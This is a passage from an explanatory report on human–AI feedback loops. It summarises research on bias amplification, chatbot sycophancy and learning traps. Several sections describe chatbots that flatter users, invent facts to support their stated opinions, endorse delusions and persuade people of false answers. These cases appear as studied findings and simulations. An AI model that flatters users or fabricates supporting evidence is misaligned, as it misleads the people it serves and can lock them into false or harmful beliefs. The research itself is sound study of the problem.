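The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. Diversity among GPT-3.5-turbo users also rose in two of the five other combinations of measure and data. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have been learning to use the models for more things.

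They also checked whether the trend changed when a new version of a model replaced an old one, since the new version had presumably learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements. For the last update to GPT-3.5-turbo, other measures gave weaker results, and one showed an upward turn (p = 0.06).

A separate analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for their identity, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity were lower after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. One of these was for topic entropy, where each update was associated with a fall of 0.106. If the calculation used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to having 10 per cent fewer equally common topics. The main measure also fell (p = 0.07), but its units have no simple interpretation.

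Several other explanations are possible. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, and four months of GPT-4 data are missing. Qiu and colleagues say their method can't rule out that something else changed around the same dates. A new version might steer people towards certain topics for reasons unrelated to what it learned from earlier users. Even if the loop reduced diversity, people might have been converging on better ideas. Users and models may well both have been learning during this period, but the study measured only the users' messages, so it can't show how each influenced the other.

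### Passing a bias from people to AI and back

Experiments can isolate parts of the loop. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time.

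The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias added, its own bias was 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the label and 53 per cent of labels are "more sad", always giving that answer matches the most labels. This network had to choose an answer, but one that reported probabilities could have given "more sad" a probability of 53 per cent.

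A new group of people then judged more faces, and saw the network's answer after giving each of their own. Their initial answers gradually became more biased, from 51 per cent "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61 per cent in the last. When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias didn't grow significantly. People changed their minds in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network and 11 per cent of disagreements with another person.

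Part of the difference came from the label. The bias rose only to 55 per cent when the researchers described the network as a person, and to about the same level when they described human answers as coming from an AI system.

In another experiment, people estimated what share of a set of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own later estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while a biased one made them more biased. The two had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. So people learn from both accurate and biased AI systems, and may not notice when their judgment gets worse.

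In the face experiment, the network learned from the first group, and the second group then learned from the network. Nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers, so the results support each direction of influence separately but don't show the bias growing over repeated cycles. The second group also wasn't hearing its own opinions repeated back, but it treated a summary of 50 people's mistakes as a separate source.

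*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) has the same gap. It argues that biases compound as each generation of models learns from decisions that earlier models influenced. It cites hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only extreme bias. Those experiments support the claim that models influence people, but the claim that biases compound across generations is an inference.

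### When a user's opinion selects the evidence

A chatbot can cause a user's opinion to be counted twice without repeating it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who states a hypothesis, receives examples generated as if it were true, and mistakes them for a fair sample of the world.

Suppose a user thinks rules A and B are equally likely. Three-quarters of the examples that fit A have some feature, and a quarter of those that fit B do. An example with the feature raises her belief in A to 75 per cent, and one without it lowers it to 25 per cent. If she names A and the chatbot generates an example from A, her belief in A rises to 62.5 per cent on average. If she names B, it falls to 37.5 per cent. She is equally likely to name either, so the average stays at 50 per cent. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, users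 as a group get no closer to the truth, but each tends to become more confident in some rule.

In one experiment, 557 people had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave the participants further sequences, all meant to fit the true rule, and the participants revised their guesses over three rounds.

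| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Five times as many people found the rule when given a random list that didn't depend on their guesses. The confidence figures are less certain because 16 per cent of people in the random condition dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, against 2 per cent in the confirming condition. The task was also abstract and had little at stake. The chatbot adapted its examples to people's guesses but had the rule from the start, so only the people were learning.

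In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate longer conversations. A user starts out thinking a true claim and a false claim are equally likely. In each round, she states one of the claims as her opinion, choosing each with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of favouring the true claim. With probability π, it flatters her by reporting whatever best supports her stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random, which is what she assumes it always does.

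Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. To become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, she needs twelve more reports for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)¹², or less than 1 per cent. With one that always flatters her, it happens in half of all conversations, because the first opinion she happens to express usually determines the rest.

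The model also shows when a false belief reinforces itself. Once she is nearly sure of the falsehood, she almost always states it, so the share of reports supporting it is π + 0.4(1 − π). This share is more than half when π is above one-sixth. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that suggest real models are sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of responses. At 50 per cent, seven in ten reports would support the falsehood.

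Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts reduces the problem but does not remove it. The chance that at least one of two facts favours the falsehood is 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent, so a chatbot that always flatters can support her mistake that often while reporting only true facts. By the same calculation as before, a nearly certain false belief would then reinforce itself if π were above about 42 per cent.

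The user in these calculations is rational only in a limited sense, because her model of the chatbot is wrong. Chandra and colleagues also simulate a user who knows how the chatbot flatters people and tries to work out how often it does. She goes wrong much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels of π, she notices the flattery and stops believing the chatbot. If the chatbot reports only true facts, she finds flattery harder to detect, and she goes wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot at every level of π from 0.2 upwards.

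The risk to this informed user is small. If she is a Bayesian with a correct model and starts at even odds, she can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very low rate could harm many people when a chatbot has a billion users. In all their simulations, only the user learns, while the chatbot responds to what she says but never changes its strategy.

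### What happens in real conversations

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a sycophantic chatbot can move people away from their first inclinations. They had 1,510 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting earnings and sharing a prize. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for their inclination than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to move people further apart.

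A second version, which the researchers instructed to be more sycophantic, brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no conversation. In tasks with correct answers, talking to the ordinary version made people more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and objections the chatbot mentions.

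This fits the Bayesian models better than it first appears, because Batista and Griffiths assume that the chatbot's examples contain nothing beyond the user's own guess, whereas the chatbot in this experiment often had information that participants hadn't considered. Whether a conversation helps seems to depend on how much of it is new. However, opinions had little chance to circulate in this experiment, because each task had one short conversation and the chatbot didn't learn between conversations.

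*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much an endorsement by the person or the chatbot raised the odds of later endorsements by either. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the person.

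At first the person influenced the chatbot more than the chatbot influenced the person, but this reversed after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest. On average, its earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, and raised the same odds for the person's next message by nearly half. This resembles double counting within a single conversation, because the chatbot's past statements become part of the text it uses to produce the next one.

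*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that common features of the conversations it examined include chatbots encouraging people's sense of grandeur and misconceptions that the chatbot is sentient. Both sides adapted to each other, although the chatbot did so only through the text it was given. The participants were mostly people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the results may not apply to ordinary users. Nobody varied the chatbot's behaviour, and something outside the conversation could have affected both sides' messages.

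The lock-in threshold depends on how much people trust AI systems, which can be a lot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed survey questions with an assistant for a little over a minute on average. Assistants in the "helpful" condition persuaded them of a false answer in 96 per cent of the final trials where they argued for one, and moved their confidence towards it by 49 points. The groups were small, and people had answered only 49 per cent of the questions correctly beforehand, so they had little knowledge with which to counter the assistant's arguments. The people learned from the assistants, but the assistants did not learn from them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers increased users' trust and dependence. If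 agreement raises trust, a loop that starts below the threshold could raise trust enough to cross it.

### Tracing a piece of evidence to its source

To check for double counting, an analyst can trace each item that supports a belief back to an observation. The analyst also needs to know whether the user's own opinion influenced the item before it reached the user.

Suppose the bookkeeper has five reasons to think a client is a slow payer. As before, she starts at even odds, and slow payers are late twice as often as prompt ones (say, 60 per cent of the time rather than 30).

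| What she has heard | Where it came from | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The client paid late in March | The bank statement | New evidence |
| The assistant drafts a stern reminder | Her own remark about March | Already counted |
| A colleague says the client pays late | The colleague asked the assistant | Already counted |
| A credit agency reports late payments | Other suppliers' invoices | New evidence |
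| The assistant points out a late payment in June | The ledger, which it searched for late payments because of her remark | New, but selected |

If she doubles the odds for every item, she reaches 32 to 1, or 97 per cent. The March payment and the agency's report justify only 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, if the report is as informative as one late payment. The June payment is real, but she can't interpret it without knowing what the assistant left out. Suppose the ledger also shows three other payments since March, all on time. Each on-time payment multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, so these three and the June payment together multiply them by 0.37. She ends at about 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent.

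Copied opinions and selected facts require different questions. For the stern reminder, she needs to ask what information the assistant had besides what she had told it. The June payment is a fact the assistant selected, so she needs to ask what it would have shown her if she had said that the client paid promptly.

If reports include numbers, she can subtract her own contribution. Suppose the assistant says that 20 payments took 12 days on average, and she knows that 10 of them were hers and averaged 11 days. The other 10 must have averaged 13 days, and only those are new to her. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the loop arises because nobody does this subtraction.

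Many items are only partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for reports with normally distributed errors of equal size. If the errors in k reports have a correlation of ρ, the reports together are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent reports. Three reports are worth three if ρ = 0, about 1.9 if ρ = 0.3, and one if ρ = 1. Two colleagues who read the same bank statement might misread it independently, so the second colleague's account adds a little, but far less than a second statement would.

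Counting only the first report from each source can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues gave language models six reports from two sources and told them to count each source once. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies.

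An assistant can help with the tracing, but its account of where a claim came from needs checking too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models give much less weight to exact repetitions. They also weighted messages according to their claimed source, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed that source. A repeat of the bookkeeper's remark could therefore gain weight if a summary attributed it to "the accounts department".

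She can check whether the assistant is repeating her own views from the conversation or a stored memory by asking the same question in a fresh session that contains none of her earlier remarks. If the answer changes, her remarks probably influenced the original. If it stays the same, the assistant may still have learned the opinion in training, from people who had picked it up from an earlier version of the assistant. To find out, developers would need to record which of their models' outputs had already been seen by the people who wrote or rated the training data.

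## Testing whether learning will settle on the false belief

An equilibrium calculation shows where a false belief could last, but not whether a learner will end up there. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner's action converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Once she has settled on an action, all her new data come from taking it. Her belief then moves onto the descriptions that best fit those data, and she wouldn't keep taking the action unless it were a best response to such a belief. But she may never settle on an action, and if there are several equilibria, the theorem doesn't show which one to expect.

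*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) describes a seller who can't stay at the only equilibrium. The seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The highest prices that customers would pay are spread evenly from 3 to 7, but the seller thinks they are spread evenly either from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy. The expected share is 37.5 per cent under the low range and 62.5 per cent under the high range, so both fit equally well. The best price is 5 if the high range is right and 4 if the low range is right. An equilibrium needs only one best-fitting belief that justifies the action, so charging 5 is an equilibrium.

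While the price is 5, the evidence favours neither range on average, so the seller's belief wanders between them, like that of the learner who allowed only 0.25 and 0.75 as the chance of heads. Eventually a run of refusals makes the low range look likelier, and the seller cuts the price to 4. Three-quarters of customers then buy, exactly as the high range predicts, so the seller raises the price back to 5. This cycle never stops, but a seller who cares only about the current sale spends a shrinking share of the time at 4, because on average the evidence pushes the seller away from 4 but not away from 5.

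### Testing an action

Fudenberg and colleagues call an action uniformly stable if behaviour very probably converges to it from every starting belief close enough to the descriptions that best fit the action's results. They prove that an action is uniformly stable exactly when it is the only best choice under every belief over those descriptions. The theorem covers one learner with finitely many actions and outcomes, however much she cares about the future.

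If an action passes the test, it beats the alternatives by some margin as long as the learner's beliefs stay near the best fits. Taking the action tends to produce data that keep the beliefs there, and is unlikely to produce a run of results misleading enough to overcome the margin. If an action fails, another action is at least as good under some best-fitting description, and a learner who starts out certain of that description could take the other action from the beginning.

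The test gives different results for two versions of the bookkeeper. In one, she is certain that no assistant gets more than 45 per cent of hard tasks right. Doing those tasks herself is then best under every rate she considers possible, so that choice is uniformly stable.

If she considers every success rate possible but expects 30 per cent, she also keeps her tasks. Because she has no data about the assistant, a rate of 80 per cent fits her data just as well, and that rate would justify delegating. Keeping her tasks is therefore not uniformly stable, and her mistake lasts only because of her initial beliefs.

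A learner may never reach an action that passes the test. In another of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, a central bank thinks the probability of a speculative attack if it pegs its currency to the dollar is either 10 per cent (the true value) or 90 per cent. Pegging is uniformly stable. But a bank that starts out nearly sure of 90 per cent lets its currency float, so it learns nothing about attacks under a peg and never tries pegging.

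When a learner thinks that her action has no effect on what she observes, every uniformly stable action has some chance of becoming permanent, whatever her starting belief, as long as she gives every description in her model some probability. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that produces one or two units and earns a × (4.5 − a − y), where a is its own output and y is its rival's. The rival sees the firm's choice before making its own. It produces two units with probability 2/3 if the firm produces one, and with probability 1/3 if the firm produces two. The firm thinks that the rival doesn't see its choice.

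| Firm's output | How often the rival produces two | What the firm expects from one unit | What the firm expects from two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2/3 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Two | 1/3 | 2.17 | 2.33 |

Either output looks best once the firm has settled on it, so luck in the early rounds can determine whether the firm permanently earns 1.83 or 2.33. A user could be in the same position if she thinks an assistant's accuracy doesn't depend on how she briefs it. If careful briefing makes the assistant more accurate, but seems worth the trouble only when the assistant is already accurate, she could settle on either careful or careless briefing.

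### Tracking how often a learner takes each action

Behaviour that never settles can still follow a regular pattern. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, track the share of time a learner has spent on each action. After many periods, these shares largely determine which descriptions fit her data best. Her beliefs determine her next action, which changes the shares, so an analyst can predict the shares without tracking every belief.

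Nyarko's monopolist, who can charge 2 or 10, shows how this works. It thinks that sales equal α − β × price, but the values it considers possible exclude the true ones. Let σ be the share of past periods in which it charged 10. For values of σ up to 1/16, the best-fitting α is 40 and the best-fitting β is:

β = (3 + 92σ) / (1 + 24σ)

| Share of periods at 10 | Best-fitting β | Revenue it expects at 10 | Revenue it expects at 2 | Next price |
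|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 100.0 | 68.0 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 3.16 | 83.9 | 67.4 | 10 |
| 1/36 | 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 | Either |
| 1/20 | 3.45 | 54.5 | 66.2 | 2 |

If it charges 10 in period t + 1, σ rises by (1 − σ)/(t + 1). If it charges 2, σ falls by σ/(t + 1). The steps shrink over time, so Esponda and colleagues replace them with smooth motion on a slower clock, on which each unit of time multiplies the number of periods by about 2.7. The rate of change of σ is then:

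- 1 − σ when σ is below 1/36
- −σ when σ is above 1/36
- anything between these two values when σ is exactly 1/36

This is a differential inclusion, which is like a differential equation but can allow more than one rate of change at some points. Here that happens where the monopolist is indifferent between the prices.

σ moves towards 1/36 whether it starts above or below that value. Suppose the monopolist charges 10 in its first ten periods. Ignoring chance variation in sales, it then charges 2 until period 360, when its share of periods at 10 has fallen to 10/360, or 1/36. After that, it charges 10 about once every 36 periods. Esponda and Pouzo show that the share converges to 1/36 with probability one from any starting point, even though the price never settles.

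The monopolist cannot detect its mistake from total revenue. In the long run it earns an average of (35 × 68 + 20)/36 = 66.7 per period, exactly what it expects, although always charging 2 would earn 68. The mismatch appears only in the sales at each price. The monopolist expects to sell 33.3 units at the lower price but sells 34, and expects to sell 6.7 at the higher price but sells 2. Constant switching therefore doesn't show that a learner is still making progress, and the same would be true of an assistant that switched between honest and flattering answers during training.

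The method works best when there are only a few actions or a single unknown number. For a single unknown number, Esponda and colleagues reduce the problem to a two-dimensional figure. When there are many actions and many unknown numbers, the inclusion can be hard to solve. Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which even the shares never settle. The method can show that learning approaches a point, but it can't prove that learning avoids an unstable one. Murooka and Yamamoto have since found conditions under which learning has no chance of ending at certain kinds of unstable point.

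### Testing a belief when learning slows down

Both tests measure fit by KL divergence, which may not be precise enough if a learner gathers less information as she becomes more confident. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) develops a test for such cases. One application is to a person who pays for feedback about her own ability and interprets it a little too favourably.

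Suppose a user wants to know how much her skill at writing prompts adds to an assistant's success rate. The probability that a task succeeds is a base rate plus her effort × her skill. Her skill is 0.3, and she thinks it could be either 0.3 or 0.5. The base rate is also 0.3, but she is certain that it is 0.2, so she credits herself with some of the assistant's successes. Her only reason to make an effort is to learn about her skill, so she makes less effort as she becomes surer of it, and she would make none if she were certain.

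| Effort | True success rate | Prediction if skill is 0.3 (true) | Prediction if skill is 0.5 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 0.315 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.450 |

At an effort of 0.25, the KL divergence is 0.024 for the true skill and 0.006 for the false one, so the false value fits better. At zero effort, the two values fit equally badly. Certainty in either value is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and we can't tell from the KL divergence at zero effort which one will last.

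Frick and colleagues instead look at beliefs just short of certainty. The true belief is unstable because a user who is nearly sure of her true skill still makes a small effort, and the results favour the false value, so she moves away from the truth. The false belief is stable because, if she is nearly sure of the false value, the results make her surer still.

To prove this, they look at how the odds between the two values change on average. At an effort of 0.25, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the true skill by 0.275/0.325 = 0.846, and each failure multiplies them by 0.725/0.675 = 1.074. The average multiplier is:

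0.375 × 0.846 + 0.625 × 1.074 = 0.989

So the odds in favour of the truth shrink by about 1.1 per cent per task on average. In general, the test raises the multipliers to some positive power q before averaging them. The false belief is locally stable if the same q keeps this average below one at every belief near, but short of, certainty in the false value. In this example, q = 1 is enough. A positive quantity that never rises on average must converge, which lets Frick and colleagues use a standard proof method that usually fails for misspecified learners.

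The size of her error hardly matters in theory. If she thought the base rate was 0.299, the false skill would still fit better whenever her effort was below about 0.01. If she became confident enough of the truth, her effort would fall below that level and the evidence would start to move her beliefs away from the truth. Frick and colleagues conclude that a vanishingly small error can make learning fail completely.

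The size of the error may matter a great deal in practice, because the theorem doesn't say how long the failure takes. With the original error and a constant effort of 0.25, moving from even odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the false skill would take about 255 tasks. With the smaller error, it would take about two million tasks even at the effort most favourable to the false value, so such a user could hold roughly correct beliefs for her whole career.

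This test allows a continuous range of actions, but it requires behaviour to change smoothly as a learner approaches certainty. Its main results assume that the learner considers a finite number of possibilities. The test also covers people who learn from each other's choices. Suppose, for example, that people judge a new product's safety partly by whether earlier customers bought it. If they even slightly underestimate how much risk others accept, they end up confident that the product has the highest level of safety they consider possible, however safe it actually is.

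### Ruling actions out when convergence is unknown

Sometimes an analyst can't solve the learning process but can still rule out most of what might happen. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, do this by elimination:

1. Start with every available action.
2. Keep an action only if it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data produced by some mixture of the actions still on the list.
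3. Repeat with the shorter list until nothing more drops out.

The surviving actions are called Berk–Nash rationalizable. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, with probability one, a learner takes every other action only finitely many times, whether or not behaviour converges. If only one action survives, behaviour converges to it.

For the seller with five prices, the first round eliminates 3, 6 and 7, because no mixture of the two ranges makes any of them the best price. The seller switches between the two remaining prices, 4 and 5. For Nyarko's monopolist, the procedure eliminates neither price, whereas the frequency method gives the exact share of each.

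Elimination works well for the overconfident consultant, who thinks her ability is 2 when it is 1. If her past efforts all lie between two limits, the return that best fits her results lies between the values of (1 + effort)/(2 + effort) at those limits. Her best effort equals that return, so each round narrows the range. The same method can bound the efforts of two equally overconfident partners on the joint task.

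| Round | Effort of the consultant working alone | Effort of each of two partners |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.250 to 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.600 to 0.625 | 0.381 to 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.615 to 0.619 | 0.453 to 0.625 |
| Limit | 0.618 | 0.544 |

Learning converges to the equilibria calculated earlier. The partners' range narrows more slowly because each one's effort depends on both the other's effort and the estimated return. The result still relies on each partner correctly judging how hard the other works. In Murooka and Yamamoto's pollution example, where each producer misjudges the other's output, learning drives their beliefs apart instead.

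### Learners who plan ahead

Patience changes the possible end points of learning less than one might expect, though it gives a learner more reason to explore and so might help her escape false beliefs. Suppose a patient learner's action frequencies settle, and all the best-fitting descriptions make the same predictions about the actions she still uses. Esponda and Pouzo prove that she has then reached a Berk–Nash equilibrium, just as a myopic learner, who considers only the current payoff, would have. She expects no further result to change her belief, so she sees nothing to gain from experimenting.

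Planning ahead can change whether the bookkeeper settles on the false belief. A patient bookkeeper may try her assistant when a myopic one would not. But Esponda and Pouzo also cite work by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack in which forward-looking learners keep seeing some benefit in experimenting, so they never settle in situations where a myopic learner would.

An advertiser that must learn both its baseline sales and the effect of its budget stops learning even if it is patient. A myopic advertiser stops because its budget varies less and less. Kaji and colleagues trace this shrinking variation to the gap between each budget and the average of past budgets. Each gap is roughly the previous one times a random factor that averages one.

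Repeatedly multiplying a number by such a factor usually shrinks it. If the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, the gap stays the same on average, but multiplying once by each leaves only 75 per cent of the original gap. The gaps shrink so quickly that the firm gathers only a limited amount of information, however long it continues. Firms that start with identical beliefs can end up too optimistic or too pessimistic about their baseline sales, depending on the results they happen to see.

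*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) extends this to firms that plan ahead. When a firm is already confident in its belief, a small experiment costs little but also teaches it little. As its confidence grows, the information becomes worth too little to justify varying its budget as much as full learning would require. For any fixed weight on the future short of perfect patience, and for almost every true pair of values that meets the paper's conditions, the firm ends up wrong about the effect of its budget.

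A firm in this position could work out in advance that its best plan will never reveal the truth and still be right to follow it, because the experiments needed to reveal the truth would cost more than the firm would gain. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could change the result. An assistant that runs a company's advertising may therefore need someone else to vary the budget, even if its developers designed it to value information.

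### Repeated retraining

Developers often deploy a model, collect data on how people respond, train a new model on those data and deploy it. A deployed model's predictions can influence the outcomes it is meant to predict, a problem that Juan Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction in 2020. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces results in the same model. When developers train by minimising cross-entropy, performative stability is the same as the best-fit condition in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, with the choice of model as the action.

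Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

sensitivity < curvature / smoothness

Sensitivity is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit. Smoothness is how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes. Together they determine how far the next model moves when the data shift, and the condition ensures that each round of changes is smaller than the one before.

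Suppose an assistant shows users a forecast, x, of the chance that they will accept each suggestion. The forecast influences users, who accept with probability 0.2 + 0.6x. If the developers minimise squared error, curvature equals smoothness, so retraining converges whenever sensitivity is below 1. Here sensitivity is 0.6, the coefficient on x. If the first forecast is 0.8, users accept 68 per cent of the time, so the next forecast is 0.68. The next two are 0.608 and 0.565, and later forecasts settle at 0.5.

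The stable forecast of 0.5 is right on average, since users accept exactly half of the suggestions under it, but it is the least accurate forecast the developers could deploy. A forecast of x has an average squared error of 0.2 + 0.2x − 0.2x², which is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and only 0.20 at x = 0 or x = 1. With a forecast of zero, users would reject four suggestions in five, so their responses would be easier to predict. Developers can't discover this by retraining, because each round compares forecasts using only data collected under the current one.

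Perdomo and colleagues therefore distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data it would produce. They show that the two are close when sensitivity is low enough. But even an optimal forecast might not help users. If only a fifth of the suggestions were worth accepting, a forecast of 1 would be as accurate as a forecast of 0, but it would lead users to accept 80 per cent of the suggestions.

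If users react against the forecast, retraining may overshoot. Suppose they accept with probability 1.1 − 1.2x, limited to between 0 and 1, so that sensitivity is now 1.2. Starting from 0.6, the forecasts move to 0.38, 0.644 and 0.327, and eventually alternate between 0 and 1. Developers who retrained on all past rounds would instead get forecasts of 0.6, 0.38, 0.512 and 0.503, approaching 0.5. Each new round makes up a smaller share of the pooled data, just as each new price has less effect on the monopolist's record. Whether a loop settles can therefore depend on how long the developers keep old data.

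The theorem assumes a loss with a single lowest point and a steady upward curve around it. Large neural networks don't generally have such a loss, so the condition isn't a guarantee for them, though it is still a guide to what makes retraining unstable.

### Choosing a test

The choice depends mainly on how many actions there are, what the analyst wants to know and how the learner uses past data.

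| Situation | Test | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| One learner with a few actions, and one action in doubt | Is it the only best choice under every best-fitting belief? | Whether the action lasts once beliefs are close to those that support it |
| A few actions, with behaviour that keeps switching | Track action frequencies | The long-run share of each action |
| A continuous choice, or learning that slows with confidence | Compare average odds just short of certainty | Whether a belief attracts or repels nearby beliefs |
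| Several learners, or a process too complex to solve | Eliminate actions that no surviving data could justify | Limits on long-run behaviour, and convergence if one action survives |
| Developers who retrain on the latest data | Compare sensitivity with curvature and smoothness | Whether retraining converges, but not whether the result is good |

The bookkeeper either delegates a task or keeps it, so an analyst would start with the test of a single action. The test of beliefs would suit her case better if she could vary how much of the assistant's work she checks and checked less as her trust grew. A loop that counts the same evidence twice needs a separate calculation, because its lock-in threshold depends on how much the parties trust each other.

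These tests generally assume that the learner faces the same problem every time. But the bookkeeper might get worse at balancing accounts the more she delegates. In *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, Esponda and Pouzo (2021) study decisions that change a lasting state, such as her skill. They show that a fixed equilibrium belief still describes steady behaviour if at least one of three conditions holds: the learner thinks that her current state doesn't affect her future one, her data lead to a single set of predictions whatever she does, or every possible state keeps recurring.

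The bookkeeper might meet none of these conditions. She may know that skills fade, she may never regain the skill to do the work unaided, and she may have no data on how quickly she would recover. The analyst would then have to follow her changing beliefs in full.

These tests don't cover learners who try to influence what their partners learn. They also assume a fixed subjective model, so they don't apply to a person who notices that her forecasts keep failing and starts to consider new explanations. Replacing the assistant with a new version can also change its subjective model. If new versions arrive every few months, a user who learns from one hard task a day may see fewer than a hundred results from each, far too few for many of these long-run predictions to come true.

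## Comparing the predictions with how people learn

The convergence theorems describe ideal Bayesians with unlimited time. Researchers have tested whether people get stuck on mistaken beliefs in the same way by giving them problems with known answers, letting them learn from feedback and comparing their final beliefs with those the theory predicts. The studies below don't involve AI systems.

### Learning from a selected sample

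The buyer of used machines misjudged their quality because his own offers determined which machines he saw. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, created a similar problem in a laboratory task. In each of 100 rounds, each of 134 participants recommended either a risky project, worth 5 if good and 1 if bad, or a safe one whose payoff varied. Two computers also made recommendations, and the majority determined which project went ahead. Participants found out whether the risky project was good only if it was chosen.

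The risky project was good a quarter of the time. For 66 of the participants, the computers always recommended it when it was good and recommended it a third of the time when it was bad. The risky projects that went ahead were therefore better than average. A participant's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed. They never disagreed about a good project, so the best policy was never to recommend the risky project.

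Someone who treats the projects she sees as a fair sample will settle at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. If she recommends the risky project whenever the safe one pays less than a cut-off x, the share of good projects among those she sees is 3/(3 + x). At x = 3 this share is one half, so the risky project seems worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, which makes 3 her best cut-off given that belief. For the other 68 participants, the computers' recommendations contained no information, and someone who reasoned this way would settle on a cut-off of 2.

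By the end, about four in five participants had stopped changing their cut-off. Their average cut-off was 2.29 with informative computers and 1.90 with uninformative ones. Someone who understood the selection would have moved in the opposite direction, down to 1. People with informative computers had seen the risky project succeed 56 per cent of the time, and they estimated its chance of being good at 48 per cent. Only three of them correctly explained the best policy.

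The theory correctly predicts the direction of the mistake but overstates its size. Even after allowing for people's dislike of risk, it predicts a gap of about 1 between the two groups, but the actual gap was 0.39. Esponda and Vespa found that the typical participant gave four to five times as much weight to rounds in which their own vote had decided the outcome, which corrected part of the bias without the participant understanding it. People also had little to gain from avoiding the mistake, since a risk-neutral person who made it in full still earned about 94 per cent of the best possible payoff.

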